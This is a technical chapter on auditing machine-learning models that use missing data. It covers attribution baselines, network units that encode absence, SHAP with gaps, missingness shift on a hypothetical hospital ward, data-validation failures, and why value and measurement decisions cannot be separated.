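The attributions of all the features add up to f(x) − f(x′) (*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, 2018). A feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline always gets zero, because its attribution is multiplied by the difference between those two values.

The choice of baseline therefore decides whether a gap shows up at all. The linear ward model with a mask column was risk = 0.20 + 0.508 × (lactate − 0.3) − 0.18 × mask. For an untested patient, whose filled-in lactate is 0.3, integrated gradients gives these attributions in percentage points:

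| Baseline | Lactate | Mask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all patients (lactate 0.3, mask 0.7) | 0 | −5.4 | −5.4 |
| Tested patient with normal lactate | +15.2 | −18.0 | −2.8 |
| Another untested patient | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three rows describe the same model and the same patient. The missing lactate test disappears from the explanation when the baseline is another untested patient. If the baseline is a normal result instead, lactate appears to raise the risk by 15.2 points, although nobody measured it.

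An attribution method can assign importance to the mask column in the ward's table, but an X-ray has no pixel that stands for "no chest drain". If a model treats the missing drain as a sign of a healthy lung, the method can assign importance only to what the image contains, such as ribs and lung tissue.

Feature visualisation also overlooks absent features. Some versions generate an image from scratch, and others search a collection for the pieces of real images that activate a unit most. If a unit is most active when there is no drain, the search returns images without drains. These images may share many other features, and the auditor can't tell from them that drains matter.

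### Units that encode absence

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, gave this kind of response a formal definition. A unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input, with everything else unchanged, lowers the unit's activity:

activity(x with the concept) < activity(x without the concept)

A concept here is any family of input patterns with a common effect on the unit, such as pictures of dog snouts.

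Encoding an absence requires a negative weight and a source of positive activity. Suppose a unit computes 1 × (fur detector) − 2 × (snout detector), and the network replaces negative results with zero, as many networks do. The unit outputs 1 for fur without a snout and 0 for fur with a snout, so it encodes the absence of a snout. Without fur, it outputs 0 whether or not there is a snout. The positive activity can also come from a constant or from an average over the previous layer.

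Hesse and colleagues trained a network small enough to check this by hand. It had to tell whether an image contained a green pixel. Each image had 1,024 pixels, of which 8 to 12 were red, blue or a mixture of the two, and half the images also had one green pixel. The network learned one detector for red and blue and another for green. Its "no green" output had a positive weight on the red and blue detector and a negative weight on the green one.

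Suppose each red or blue pixel adds 0.1 to the "no green" score and each green pixel subtracts 2. An image with ten pixels that are red or blue, and the rest black, scores 1. With a black baseline, integrated gradients assigns 0.1 to each of those ten pixels and zero to the 1,014 black ones. A reader would conclude that the network looks for red and blue, which is true but leaves out green, the only thing that separates the two classes. The image patches that most activate the output are also red and blue.

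Counterfactual explanations, another kind of tool, search for a change that would alter the prediction. Hesse and colleagues tried one that swaps pieces between two images. It found the green pixel but couldn't show whether the network relied on the pixel's presence, its absence or both.

### Looking where the concept is present

The first remedy, which Hesse and colleagues call non-target attribution, is to compute the attribution for a class on inputs from other classes. In the invented example, the auditor computes attributions for the "no green" score on an image that has a green pixel. The ten red and blue pixels still get 0.1 each, the green one gets −2, and the total is −1. The green pixel's negative attribution shows that the "no green" score depends on green being absent.

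The second is to reverse feature visualisation and search for the inputs that make a unit least active. The search has to use the unit's sum before the network replaces negative values with zero, because afterwards a strongly suppressed unit looks the same as an inactive one. For the "no green" output, this search returns green pixels.

Both calculations existed before, but reading their results as evidence about absent concepts is new. Hesse and colleagues note that a common method of attacking image classifiers already computes gradients for a class other than the correct one, and that earlier researchers had tried minimising activity.

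### Evidence from image classifiers

Hesse and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks do this, using three that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. For each unit in a late layer, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most, pasted a small patch into a random corner of each, and measured the unit's activity again. The table gives the averages over all units.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
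|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

The random patches control for the damage that any pasted square does. In VGG19, they lowered the average activity from 2.98 to 2.68, while the least-activating patches lowered it to 0.94. An older method, which labels units with logical rules such as "water and NOT blue", did not find these patterns. Pasting in the concepts its rules negated had almost the same effect as random patches.

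In a statistical test, the least-activating patches affected all 512 of VGG19's units, 2,036 of ResNet-50's 2,048, and 615 of the transformer's 768. These counts are less informative than they seem, because a unit with any sizeable negative weights would probably pass. The definition requires only that some concept lower the unit's activity, and the researchers picked the most suppressive patches from a very large collection of photographs.

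Auditors care more about whether the suppression changes predictions. For every photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, Hesse and colleagues found the unit most important to the prediction and pasted its eight least-activating patches around the photograph's border. The prediction changed in 84% of cases, against 8% with random patches. But a patch showing part of another animal can also add evidence for that animal. When the researchers allowed the patches only to lower activity, the prediction changed in 8.2% of cases, against 3.5% with random patches. So absence affects this network's predictions, though most of the 84% apparently came from the evidence the patches added.

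The patches also suggest that these units help rule out similar breeds. A unit that responded to Border Collies was least active on patches showing Leonbergers, another long-haired breed. Ruling out a similar breed helps most when the animal's own features are hard to see, for example when something hides its snout. The evidence for this role is a handful of examples that the researchers selected by eye.

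### A coloured patch on skin lesions

Hesse and colleagues' most useful experiment for auditors involves a shortcut that an ordinary check would have missed. In a public collection of skin photographs, benign (harmless) lesions often appear next to a colourful patch, so a model can learn to look for the patch. The researchers exaggerated this pattern by adding a coloured patch to every benign training image and no malignant ones.

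They then trained three versions of a network. The first had no correction. The second had a penalty on the patch's attribution for the benign score on benign images, which is the usual way to discourage a known shortcut. The third had that penalty and another on the patch's attribution for the malignant score on the same images. The table shows each version's accuracy, averaged over benign and malignant images.

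| Training | Patch on benign images | No patches | Patch on malignant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Penalty on presence | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Penalty on presence and absence | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

The network computes a benign score and a malignant score and chooses the higher one. A patch can therefore push it toward a benign prediction by raising the benign score or lowering the malignant one. The usual penalty blocks only the first effect. The second version could still give a high malignant score without a patch and a low one with a patch, and it correctly identified only 17% of the malignant lesions that had a patch.

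An auditor checking the second version would normally take benign images with a patch and ask what supported the benign score. The share of attribution inside the patch had fallen from 0.40 to 0.08, close to the third version's 0.07, so the correction would seem to have worked. Malignant images from the training data would not have helped, because they had no patch. Accuracy on images without patches was 0.77, not far below the 0.81 of a network that had never seen a patch. An auditor would see the reliance clearly only by explaining the malignant score on benign images, where the patch had a strong negative attribution.

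With two classes, the auditor can do less work by explaining the benign score minus the malignant score, since this difference determines the prediction. A patch that lowers the malignant score raises the difference, so it would show up on the same benign images.

The third version was less biased but still relied on the patches. Hesse and colleagues describe it as largely free of the bias because its accuracy on patch-free images, 0.81, matched that of the network trained without patches. But if it had ignored the patches, moving them to the malignant images should have made little difference. Instead, its accuracy fell to 0.59, and it missed 57% of malignant lesions with a patch. In a repeat with a vision transformer, the extra penalty raised accuracy in the reversed condition only from 0.56 to 0.60. It raised accuracy more, from 0.46 to 0.64, when only half the training images had the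 bias.

Hesse and colleagues also note that the extra attributions roughly doubled the computation in the skin experiment. The computation grows with the number of classes, since each image may need an explanation for every class it doesn't belong to. Explaining only the images that contain a unit's least-activating patches can reduce the work. Attributions are also noisy, and a negative one does not by itself prove that the model encodes an absence. In a test of the reduced procedure, the selected images had an average negative attribution of 178, compared with 112 for randomly chosen images. An auditor who finds a negative attribution should therefore add the object to an image that lacks it and see whether the score falls. All the experiments used image classifiers, and Hesse and colleagues suggest that models for tables may have less need to encode absence internally, because their inputs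 can include it explicitly.

### Absence rules in a language model

There is some evidence of the same behaviour in text. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) studies the attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model. Attention heads let the model draw on earlier words when it processes the current one. Each head divides its attention among the words so far, in shares that add up to 1. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into simpler features, and looked for rules that describe when each feature is active.

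One feature seemed to mark web addresses because it became active at "com" when "://" came earlier in the text. But it was suppressed if "twitter" also appeared, so the rule was closer to "a web address, and no twitter". The mechanism differs from the one in the green-pixel network. "Twitter" subtracted very little directly, with a weight of −0.007 compared with +0.119 for "://", but it attracted more attention, which left a smaller share for "://".

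To test such rules, Friedman and colleagues took texts that activated a feature and put one to four copies of the suppressing word in front. On average, activity fell further with each copy. They tested only the model's first layer. Absence rules appear common in this model, but how common is uncertain. The paper gives three different figures (over a quarter of features, over a third, and a majority), and its counting method is rough because it examines only the strongest pair of words for each feature. GPT-2 small is also tiny by the standards of 2026.

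Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, or by having another language model help them do so. Those texts rarely contain the suppressing word because it lowers the feature's activation, just as the top images for a "no drain" unit contain no drains. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a feature's main pattern also contained the suppressing word, so an auditor has a fair chance of finding the word by reading texts that match the pattern but don't activate the feature.

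### Pertinent negatives

Doctors have long explained diagnoses partly by what a patient does not have. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues brought this practice into machine learning in *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018). They borrowed the medical terms "pertinent negative", for a factor whose absence is necessary for the classification, and "pertinent positive", for one whose presence is minimally sufficient for it. In their medical example, the pertinent negatives are sputum and chills.

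A pertinent negative is a small addition to the input that would change the model's answer. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding one is therefore the same problem as finding a counterfactual explanation, so auditors can use the faster methods that exist for counterfactuals.

The approach requires a clear definition of "nothing". Hesse and colleagues point out that the image experiments used only handwritten digits, where a black pixel means no ink. In an ordinary photograph, a black pixel may be part of a shadow or a dog, so adding and removing features is less straightforward.

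On the ward, a pertinent negative could also mislead. For an untested patient, adding a high lactate result raises the predicted risk from 2.0% to 55.6%, so the absence of a high result is a pertinent negative. But it would also be one for a model that treats the blank as unknown and predicts 20%, so it can't distinguish the two models. To find out how the blank itself affects the prediction, the auditor has to add a normal result, as in the blanking test.

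### Shapley values when a table has gaps

For tables, auditors most often use SHAP, an attribution method built on Shapley values from game theory. The Shapley value of a feature is its average contribution to the prediction when the features become known one at a time, in random order:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here p is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known.

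If lactate is the only column, its Shapley value is the patient's predicted risk minus the average risk of 7.4%. A model that has learned the ward's death rates exactly gives +48.2 percentage points for a high result, −2.6 for a normal one and −5.4 for a blank. SHAP charts usually rank columns by the average absolute value, which for lactate is 8.7 points. About 44% of that comes from the blanks. The chart shows only the overall average, so a reader will probably assume it measures the importance of lactate levels. The auditor should compute the average separately for patients with and without a result.

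SHAP's vocabulary can add to the confusion. Under one of the method's founding rules, "missingness", a missing feature must get no attribution (*A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, 2025). In that rule, "missing" means that the explanation method has left the feature out of its calculation. A blank in a patient's record is not "missing" in this sense and can have a large Shapley value.

The size of a missing value's Shapley value depends on how the team handled the gap. In *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) proved that in a linear model with one feature, a gap filled with the average gets a Shapley value of exactly zero. That zero is correct for the model, because the filled-in value leaves the prediction at the average. By contrast, when boosted trees received the blanks directly, in data on Californian house prices with 40%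 of the values deleted, a missing income figure had a Shapley value of up to about +1.6, and missing coordinates had values down to about −1.2.

Vo and colleagues deleted the values completely at random, so the gaps carried no information about house prices. The gaps still affected the trees' predictions, perhaps because a tree has to send every blank down some branch, along with houses that are expensive or cheap. A large Shapley value for a gap can therefore be a sign that the model relies on the gap, but it is not evidence that the gap is informative.

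They also found that the most accurate predictions did not come with the most faithful explanations. With 20% of the housing data missing, boosted trees without imputation had the second-lowest prediction error of seven methods, but their Shapley values were the furthest from those of a model fitted to the complete data. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the trees, because the reference was a linear model, and different kinds of model can have different Shapley values even when no data is missing. Among the imputation methods, which allow a better comparison, missForest had the lowest prediction error, but its Shapley values were the second closest to the reference, behind those of DIMV.

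Better imputation may not solve the problem. In *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) simulated studies in which three sites each failed to record a different pair of the ten features. In the simplest case, filling the gaps with averages gave Shapley values with a mean squared error of 0.118, nearly all of it systematic. Predicting each missing value from the other columns did no better, at 0.120. Their own method starts from a site with complete records and uses the others only to reduce noise, without filling the gaps. This lowered the error to 0.052, but the method needs enough complete records, and with only 100 it made the estimates worse.

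Both papers measure the distance from the Shapley values that complete data would have given. That is the right measure for a researcher who wants to know how much a feature matters in the world, but an auditor usually wants to know what a particular model does with the records it actually gets, including their gaps. If the explanation changes when the team changes its imputation, it may still be accurate, because the team has changed the model. Filling the gaps just to make the explanation cleaner would hide the behaviour the auditor wants to examine.

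*ITU-DESC* (2026) used 38 features from the UK Biobank to predict who would develop dementia. The team filled gaps with random draws, which removes any information the gaps carry, and then refitted the model with the blanks left in. The same six features, including age and a genetic risk score, ranked highest both times. Length of mobile phone use fell from 25th to 34th place, and the team based its interpretation mainly on features that ranked highly both times. An auditor could use the same comparison to look for features whose importance depends on their gaps. In the ward example, random draws would reduce lactate's average Shapley value from 8.7 points to 6.4. A stable ranking doesn't rule out reliance on gaps, because a column can stay in first place while much of its importance shifts from its gaps to its values.

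### Cues that nobody suspects

Explanation tools would be most useful if they could reveal a shortcut that the auditor had not thought of. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether they can. The researchers trained image networks to rely on an artificial cue, such as a hospital tag pasted onto the hand X-rays of children before puberty. To confirm this reliance, they added the cue to other images and kept the networks that switched to the associated class more than 85% of the time. They compared these with networks that switched less than 10% of the time.

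Attribution usually highlighted the tag when an image contained it, but when the tag was absent, the explanations gave no clear warning that anything was wrong with the network. The methods also gave false alarms. In a task on dog breeds, the researchers scored how closely each explanation matched one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 as a perfect match. Integrated gradients scored 0.79 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.77 for the one that ignored it. The methods also failed to reveal reliance on a blurred background, a cue that was hard to see, even when the researchers knew about it.

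They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a network for use. Without a warning about possible cues, the median rating for a network that relied on one was 4 with no explanation and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the network. With a warning, only the method that tests for a concept the user names in advance brought the median down to 2.

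Adebayo and colleagues advise auditors to use inputs that contain the suspected cue and to explain the class associated with it. This advice can fail, as it did in the skin-lesion experiment, where the patch was associated with the benign class and the second network passed this check. When a cue's absence matters, the auditor also has to explain the other class.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied directly in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They trained 100 networks that relied on a cue and 100 that didn't, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from their explanations alone. On one set of simple images, the classifier was right about 98% to 100% of the time for networks it had not seen, even when the attribution maps came from images that lacked the cue and belonged to unrelated classes. On another set, it was right only 59% to 69% of the time for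 such images. The explanations therefore contained information that people couldn't see. But the classifier had learned from many networks with the cue it was looking for, and an auditor who has only one network and doesn't know which cue to look for has no such training set.

Recent work is more encouraging. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that audits with explanation tools have repeatedly found unexpected faults in accurate models. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes a method that finds and names shortcuts from a network's weights, without examples where the shortcuts fail. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), an automated procedure clearly identified three of the four shortcuts that sound classifiers had learned, and raised no false alarms. It described the fourth,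 the sound of wind, only as a continuous noise.

These successes may not extend to absent cues. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, tests each candidate cue on texts that contain it but for which the associated label is wrong. The cue passes if the model chooses that label more often on these texts than it does when the cue is absent. If the model associates a word's absence with a label, the word's presence would lower that rate, and the word would fail the test unless someone had also paired it with the opposite label.

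An auditor can search for the inputs that least activate a unit, or that produce the lowest score, without having to name a cue first. But the search can find only cues that vary within the collection of inputs. If every patient in an X-ray collection had a drain, or none did, no search through those images would show that drains matter, so the collection should include cases from other wards or hospitals. The results are only candidates, and somebody who knows the field has to recognise what the images have in common.

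## Checking whether the signal survives a change of practice

After showing that a model relies on gaps in the data, an auditor has to find out whether those gaps will keep predicting the outcome. A hospital can suddenly change what it records by buying a cheaper test, rewriting a guideline or updating a form, even if its patients stay the same.

### The same patients with different gaps

Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, gave this problem its name and a formal definition. A missingness shift occurs when the features and outcomes follow the same pattern in two settings but the missingness mechanism differs. If p describes the setting where the model was trained and q the setting where people use it, then

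p(X, Y) = q(X, Y), but p(M | X, Y) ≠ q(M | X, Y)

One example comes from a regional healthcare provider whose records marked 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19. According to public health data, the true figure for the region's adults was between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had probably got the vaccine at a pharmacy or a football stadium, and nobody had told the provider. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would jump without any change in anyone's health.

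The mechanism behind the gaps can also differ between two places at the same time. *Incomplete Family History and Meeting Algorithmic Criteria for Genetic Evaluation* compared records of relatives' cancers at two large US health systems. The gaps followed systematic patterns at one and appeared completely random at the other, so a model that had learned from the gaps at the first would have gained little from them at the second.

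### An outage and a universal test on the ward

The ward's model predicts a 55.6% risk of death for a high lactate, 4.8% for a normal one and 2.0% for a blank. In a laboratory outage, when nobody gets a test, it therefore predicts 20 deaths among the 1,000 patients, but 74 die. (The true number might be higher, because some patients would miss a treatment that a high result would have prompted.)

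Now suppose the ward tests everyone, and 14 of the 700 patients whom doctors would have left untested turn out to have high lactate. The records have no gaps any more, so one might expect the model to do better. It predicts

104 × 55.6% + 896 × 4.8% ≈ 100 deaths

when there are still only 74. A normal result used to come from a patient who had worried a doctor, and 4.8% of those patients died. Most normal results now come from patients who worried nobody. A model fitted only to the 300 tested patients would make the same error, although its training data had no gaps at all. If 210 of the formerly untested patients had high lactate, which the old records can't rule out, the prediction would be 200 deaths.

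For comparison, the table includes a model trained with random values in place of the missing lactate results, so it could not learn from which results were missing. It predicts 18.1% for a high result, 2.8% for a normal one and 7.4% for a missing one.

| Change on the ward | Deaths predicted, model that uses gaps | Deaths predicted, random results in gaps | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 74 | 74 |
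| Nobody tested | 20 | 74 | 74 |
| Everyone tested, 14 more high results | 100 | 44 | 74 |
| Everyone tested, 210 more high results | 200 | 74 | 74 |

The second model's predictions are wrong for individual patients even where its totals are correct, so it is less safe than it looks. Under the old practice, it predicts a 7.4% risk of death for untested patients, of whom 2.0% die. During the outage, it predicts 7.4% for everyone, which matches the total number of deaths but doesn't help in deciding whom to see first. Its predictions are also badly wrong in the third row, because the random draws were based on the assumption that 30% of untested patients had high lactate.

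### The curse of knowing

Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, argues that a model that uses missing data as a signal depends on the measurement practice that produced it. He simulated 20,000 people, about 34% of whom had the outcome. One feature could be measured. A second, which was never recorded, affected both the outcome and whether the first was measured. He trained models with about half the measurements missing, then applied them to 20,000 new simulated people under four measurement practices.

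The table shows two of his methods. One fills gaps with zero and adds a mask, and the other uses multiple imputation. The error is the average predicted risk minus the average true risk, in percentage points.

| Practice when the model is used | Error, zero and mask | AUC, zero and mask | Error, multiple imputation | AUC, multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | −0.4 | 0.699 | −0.5 | 0.622 |
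| Everyone measured | +10.4 | 0.663 | −4.2 | 0.663 |
| Random half measured | −2.4 | 0.541 | −4.3 | 0.663 |
| Nobody measured | −15.1 | 0.500 | not possible | not possible |

Under the old practice, the model with the mask did better than a model trained and tested on complete data (AUC 0.663). The mask gave it some information about the feature that nobody recorded. After the change, the model with the mask overestimated the risk when everyone was measured and underestimated it when nobody was, as on the ward.

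Multiple imputation seems to cope much better with random gaps, but its AUC of 0.663 in the third row is probably too high. Groenwold used the outcome to fill the gaps and says he handled gaps the same way when applying the model, but nobody knows the outcome when making a real prediction. With half the measurements missing at random, a method without the outcome could hardly match one with every measurement.

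Groenwold calls the underlying problem the curse of knowing. Once a doctor learns that ordering a cholesterol test is itself a sign of risk, that knowledge can affect whether she orders it, which changes what an order indicates about the patient. He expects this to happen more with a printed score chart, which lists the model's inputs, than with software that flags patients without showing them.

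A model can also change the practice even if nobody knows how the model works. Suppose the ward's doctors see a predicted risk of 2% for patients they have not yet tested and, reassured, skip half of the 300 tests they would otherwise have ordered. If they choose which tests to skip more or less at random, 850 patients now have no result, and 44 of them die, compared with the 17 deaths the model predicts. Retraining would raise the predicted risk for patients with no result to 5.2%, doctors would respond to the new figure, and the pattern of missing results would change again.

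An alert can have the opposite effect. If the software flags anyone above 4%, a patient who gets a routine test with a normal result moves from 2.0% to 4.8% and sets off the alert. Staff may then order more tests, and each one could further raise the risk estimate from a similar model.

Before a hospital starts using a model, the auditor should ask who will see its output and whether they might order or skip a test because of it. Once the model is in use, the auditor can compare testing rates for patients who score just above and just below the alert threshold. A sudden jump there would suggest that the alerts are affecting who gets tested, and so changing the model's own inputs.

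### When a feature stops arriving

Software can cause a version of this problem without any change in what doctors do. A program that can't fetch a value will often pass on a default, such as 0 or −1, to keep the rest of the system running. Suppose an update cuts the link between the laboratory and the ward's model. Doctors still see the results on their own screens, so care goes on as before, and 74 patients die. The model predicts 20 deaths if the software sends blanks, as in the outage, and 48 if it sends "normal" for everyone.

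*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019), as recounted in ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper*, gives an example based on a real outage at Google. A model was trained every day on the previous day's queries. An upstream request for data began to fail for some records and returned the error code −1. Since −1 was also a valid value for that feature, nothing looked wrong. The error codes entered the live data, which later became training data, so the model began to learn from them.

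*TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017) describes another case at Google, in the system that ranks apps in the Google Play store. The model had been working well enough that nobody noticed a fault until the team compared the live system's logs with the training data from the same day. A few features were always present in training and always missing from the logs. In a controlled online experiment, removing this mismatch raised the rate of app installations from the store's main page by 2%.

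Another check needs only the live data. Baylor and colleagues' software keeps a schema, which describes what the data should look like and sets the minimum share of records that must contain each feature. On the ward, about 30% of patients have a lactate result, so on a day with 50 new patients, about 15 should have one, and anything from 9 to 21 would be unremarkable. A day with none would almost certainly mean a fault or an outage.

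A minimum share of recorded results won't catch a default value, because a column full of "normal" looks complete. The auditor also needs a maximum share or a check on the values. High results usually make up 30% of those recorded, so a week without any should raise an alarm even if the number of results looks typical.

Neither check would detect the change if the ward kept testing 30% of its patients but chose them at random. The column would look much the same, but the death rate among untested patients would rise from 2.0% to 7.4%. To catch this, the auditor can compare tested and untested patients on columns that are always full, such as age and heart rate, and see whether the difference between the groups shrinks. Deaths among untested patients are more direct evidence but take longer to observe.

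Baylor and colleagues found that users tend to switch off data checks that raise too many false alarms or are hard to understand. Users prefer a message such as "this value is out of range" to one saying that a statistical distance has exceeded a threshold. When the researchers first offered a related tool, which tests a new model before release, no product team had asked for it and few turned it on. Teams became eager for it after a failure it would have prevented.

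### When predictions stay valid

Some changes in practice do no harm. Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Robust prediction under missingness shifts*, worked out when the best possible predictor stays the same. For a record with a given pattern of gaps m, that predictor is

f_m(x_obs) = Σ f(x_obs, x_mis) × P(x_mis | x_obs, M = m)

where the sum runs over the possible missing values. Here f is the right prediction for a complete record, and the second factor is the probability of each possible missing value. Rockenschaub and colleagues assume that f is the same in both settings, so a change of practice can affect only the second factor. If the gaps are MAR, the second factor becomes P(x_mis | x_obs), which depends only on the patients, who haven't changed.

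Gaps of this kind are called ignorable, and they generally have to be ignorable both in the training data and where the model is used. The laboratory outage causes completely random gaps, but it still ruins the ward's predictions because the gaps in the training data were not random.

Suppose instead that the ward had recorded whether a clinician was worried about each patient, and that doctors tested exactly the 300 patients who worried them. The gaps would then be ignorable. In an outage, the best predictor would give those 300 patients a 20% risk and the others 2%, for a total of 74 predicted deaths. But the training data would contain no untested patient who had worried a clinician, so a boosted tree might send such a patient down the branch for blanks and predict 2%. The auditor therefore has to check both that the gaps are ignorable and that the training data includes enough of the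 combinations of recorded values and gaps that will occur after the change.

Zhou and colleagues show how bad the second problem can get when nobody keeps a mask. In one version of their example, x₂ is −3x₁ plus noise, and the outcome is 3x₁ + x₂ plus more noise. Both features are present in training, so the model learns the weights 3 and 1. Later, x₁ goes missing and the software records it as 0. If each noise term has a variance of 1, the model's average squared error is 10, while predicting the average outcome for everyone would give an error of 2. Other choices of numbers can make this ratio arbitrarily large.

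Even when the best predictor doesn't change, a trained model only approximates it. Rockenschaub and colleagues simulated 100,000 records with 50 columns, trained several kinds of model with half the values missing, and tested them with a quarter or none missing. They also introduced NeuMISE, a slightly modified version of an earlier network called NeuMiss. Both networks refine a list of numbers, one per column, over several rounds. NeuMiss adjusts the entries for observed columns, so it changes complete records the most, even though they almost never appear in training. NeuMISE adjusts only the entries for missing columns, so it leaves complete records unchanged.

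When the share of missing values fell from a half to a quarter, NeuMISE stayed closest to the best predictor. On complete records, NeuMiss repeatedly did worse than predicting the average for everyone. NeuMISE was less robust, though, when missing values became more common.

The largest failures came when the outcome influenced which values were missing. A model that received the mask, and NeuMiss, both predicted better than the true rule for complete data, because the pattern of missing values revealed part of the outcome. After the change in practice, they often did worse than predicting the average. Two methods that ignored the pattern were the least accurate before the change but kept their accuracy after it. Rockenschaub and colleagues used only one formula for the outcome, even in the part of the study based on real birth records, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to other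 data. Still, the results suggest that a team that picks the most accurate model on last year's records may be picking the one most vulnerable to a change in practice.

### What a data source seems to be worth

A hospital that finds a test useful will probably order it more often, so the finding itself causes a missingness shift. Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025), in *ICYM2I*, examined how far such findings can mislead. Researchers usually use only complete records to compare models with and without a data source, and those records can differ from the rest.

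Their smallest example has two random bits and an outcome that is 1 when the bits differ. Neither bit alone predicts the outcome. But suppose the second bit is missing 80% of the time when the first is 1, and 20% of the time when it is 0. The first bit is then 0 in 80% of the complete records, and in those records the outcome equals the second bit. A model given only the second bit has an AUC of 0.80 on the complete records but 0.49, about chance, on the full data. Paying to collect the second bit for everyone would therefore not make it possible to drop the first.

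Their correction weights each complete record by 1 divided by its probability of being complete. Here, records whose first bit is 1 count 5 times and the others 1.25 times, which restores the original balance. The weights must be applied in both training and testing, after which the AUC returns to 0.49.

Choi and colleagues then asked whether chest X-rays add anything to electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) in detecting structural heart disease. Of 98,397 patients at a New York hospital, only 12,587 had an X-ray. They used partial information decomposition, which splits the information two sources give about an outcome into what each provides alone, what they share, and what appears only when they are combined. The information that only the X-rays provided was about 5% of the total before the correction and 1.8% after it.

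That drop is weaker evidence about X-rays than it seems, because the X-rays' own information was about 0.01 bits both times. Their share fell because the estimated total rose from 0.22 to 0.57 bits, nearly all of it information that the two sources share. That rise is hard to explain, since the combined model's AUC barely changed, from 0.82 to 0.83. In both analyses, X-rays add little.

The correction also requires the gaps to be MAR, so that the weights can be calculated from recorded data. It would fail on the ward, where nothing in the record explains why doctors tested one patient and not another. No weighting of the 300 tested patients can therefore make them represent the other 700.

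### Why value and decision can't be separated

An auditor would benefit from knowing how much of a model's accuracy comes from the lactate value and how much from the decision to measure it, since the contribution from the value should better survive a change of practice. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, an auditor cannot determine this split from the records.

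One obstacle is that nobody knows the lactate of the untested patients. On the ward, knowing who was tested lowers the log-loss from 0.264 to 0.219, and also knowing the 300 results lowers it to 0.171. Measuring the other 700 patients without changing their care would have left the log-loss at 0.171 if their lactate was unrelated to death, or lowered it to about 0.102 if the 14 who died were exactly the 14 with high lactate. Compared with knowing only who was tested, knowing everyone's lactate would lower the log-loss by 0.048 in the first case and 0.117 in the second, and the existing records fit both.

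The other option is to use the column as stored, with a code such as −1 for a missing result. But that column contains the decision as well as the value, so partial information decomposition will show the decision as having no information of its own and everything it reveals as "shared" with lactate. This would happen even if the measured results were random numbers. Shahin and colleagues prove that every standard version of the method has this problem.

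Changing the code doesn't help. If the analyst keeps only tested patients, the decision to test is the same for all of them, so the analysis can't measure its effect. If the analyst fills in the missing values, the result depends on the values chosen, as in the ward comparison, where the mask's apparent benefit ranged from zero to 0.061. The auditor can still measure how a blank changes a particular model's output, because that doesn't require knowing the untested patients' lactate.

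### What agreement between hospitals can show

Another common argument is that a model that works equally well in several hospitals must have learned biology, because biology is the same everywhere while habits differ. Shahin and colleagues examined this argument too. Suppose a model turns each record into a score, and patients with the same score die at the same rate in every hospital. Does it follow that the same bodily state carries the same risk everywhere?

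They prove that three conditions together guarantee equal death rates. The same bodily state must carry the same risk in each hospital. Neither the score nor the decision to test may affect the outcome in any other way. And patients with the same score must have the same mix of bodily states in each hospital. If the death rates differ, at least one condition is false, but the data can't show which.

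Their worked example has two hospitals, A and B, and a model that flags patients for sepsis. The flag is right for 90% of patients with sepsis and 90% of those without. In both hospitals, 80% of patients with sepsis die and 20% of the others do. The hospitals differ only in how many patients have sepsis.

| Out of 1,000 patients | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Have sepsis | 300 | 700 |
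| Flagged | 340 | 660 |
| Flagged and have sepsis | 270 | 630 |
| Flagged and die | 230 | 510 |
| Death rate among the flagged | 67.6% | 77.3% |

The death rates among flagged patients differ by 9.6 percentage points before rounding, because false alarms make up a larger share of the flags in hospital A. But the records would look the same if the flag were always right and hospital B gave worse care. Moving a patient with sepsis from A to B would then raise the risk of death by 9.6 points, whereas it makes no difference if false alarms cause the gap. About 340 flagged patients per hospital would usually be enough to detect the gap, but auditors could not tell the two explanations apart by collecting more records of this kind.

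Agreement between hospitals is not conclusive either, because differences can cancel out. Suppose half the patients with a certain score are of one type and half are of another. Both types have a 20% risk of death in one hospital, but in the other the risks are 10% and 30%. The death rate at that score is 20% in both hospitals, even though each type's risk differs between them. Shahin and colleagues point out that such exact cancellation would be an unusual coincidence, so repeated agreement across many hospitals and tests is still some evidence, but for all three conditions together rather than for the biological one alone.

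The sepsis example uses invented numbers and has no missing values. Missing values make the problem worse, because patients in the same condition will get different scores at hospitals that order tests differently.
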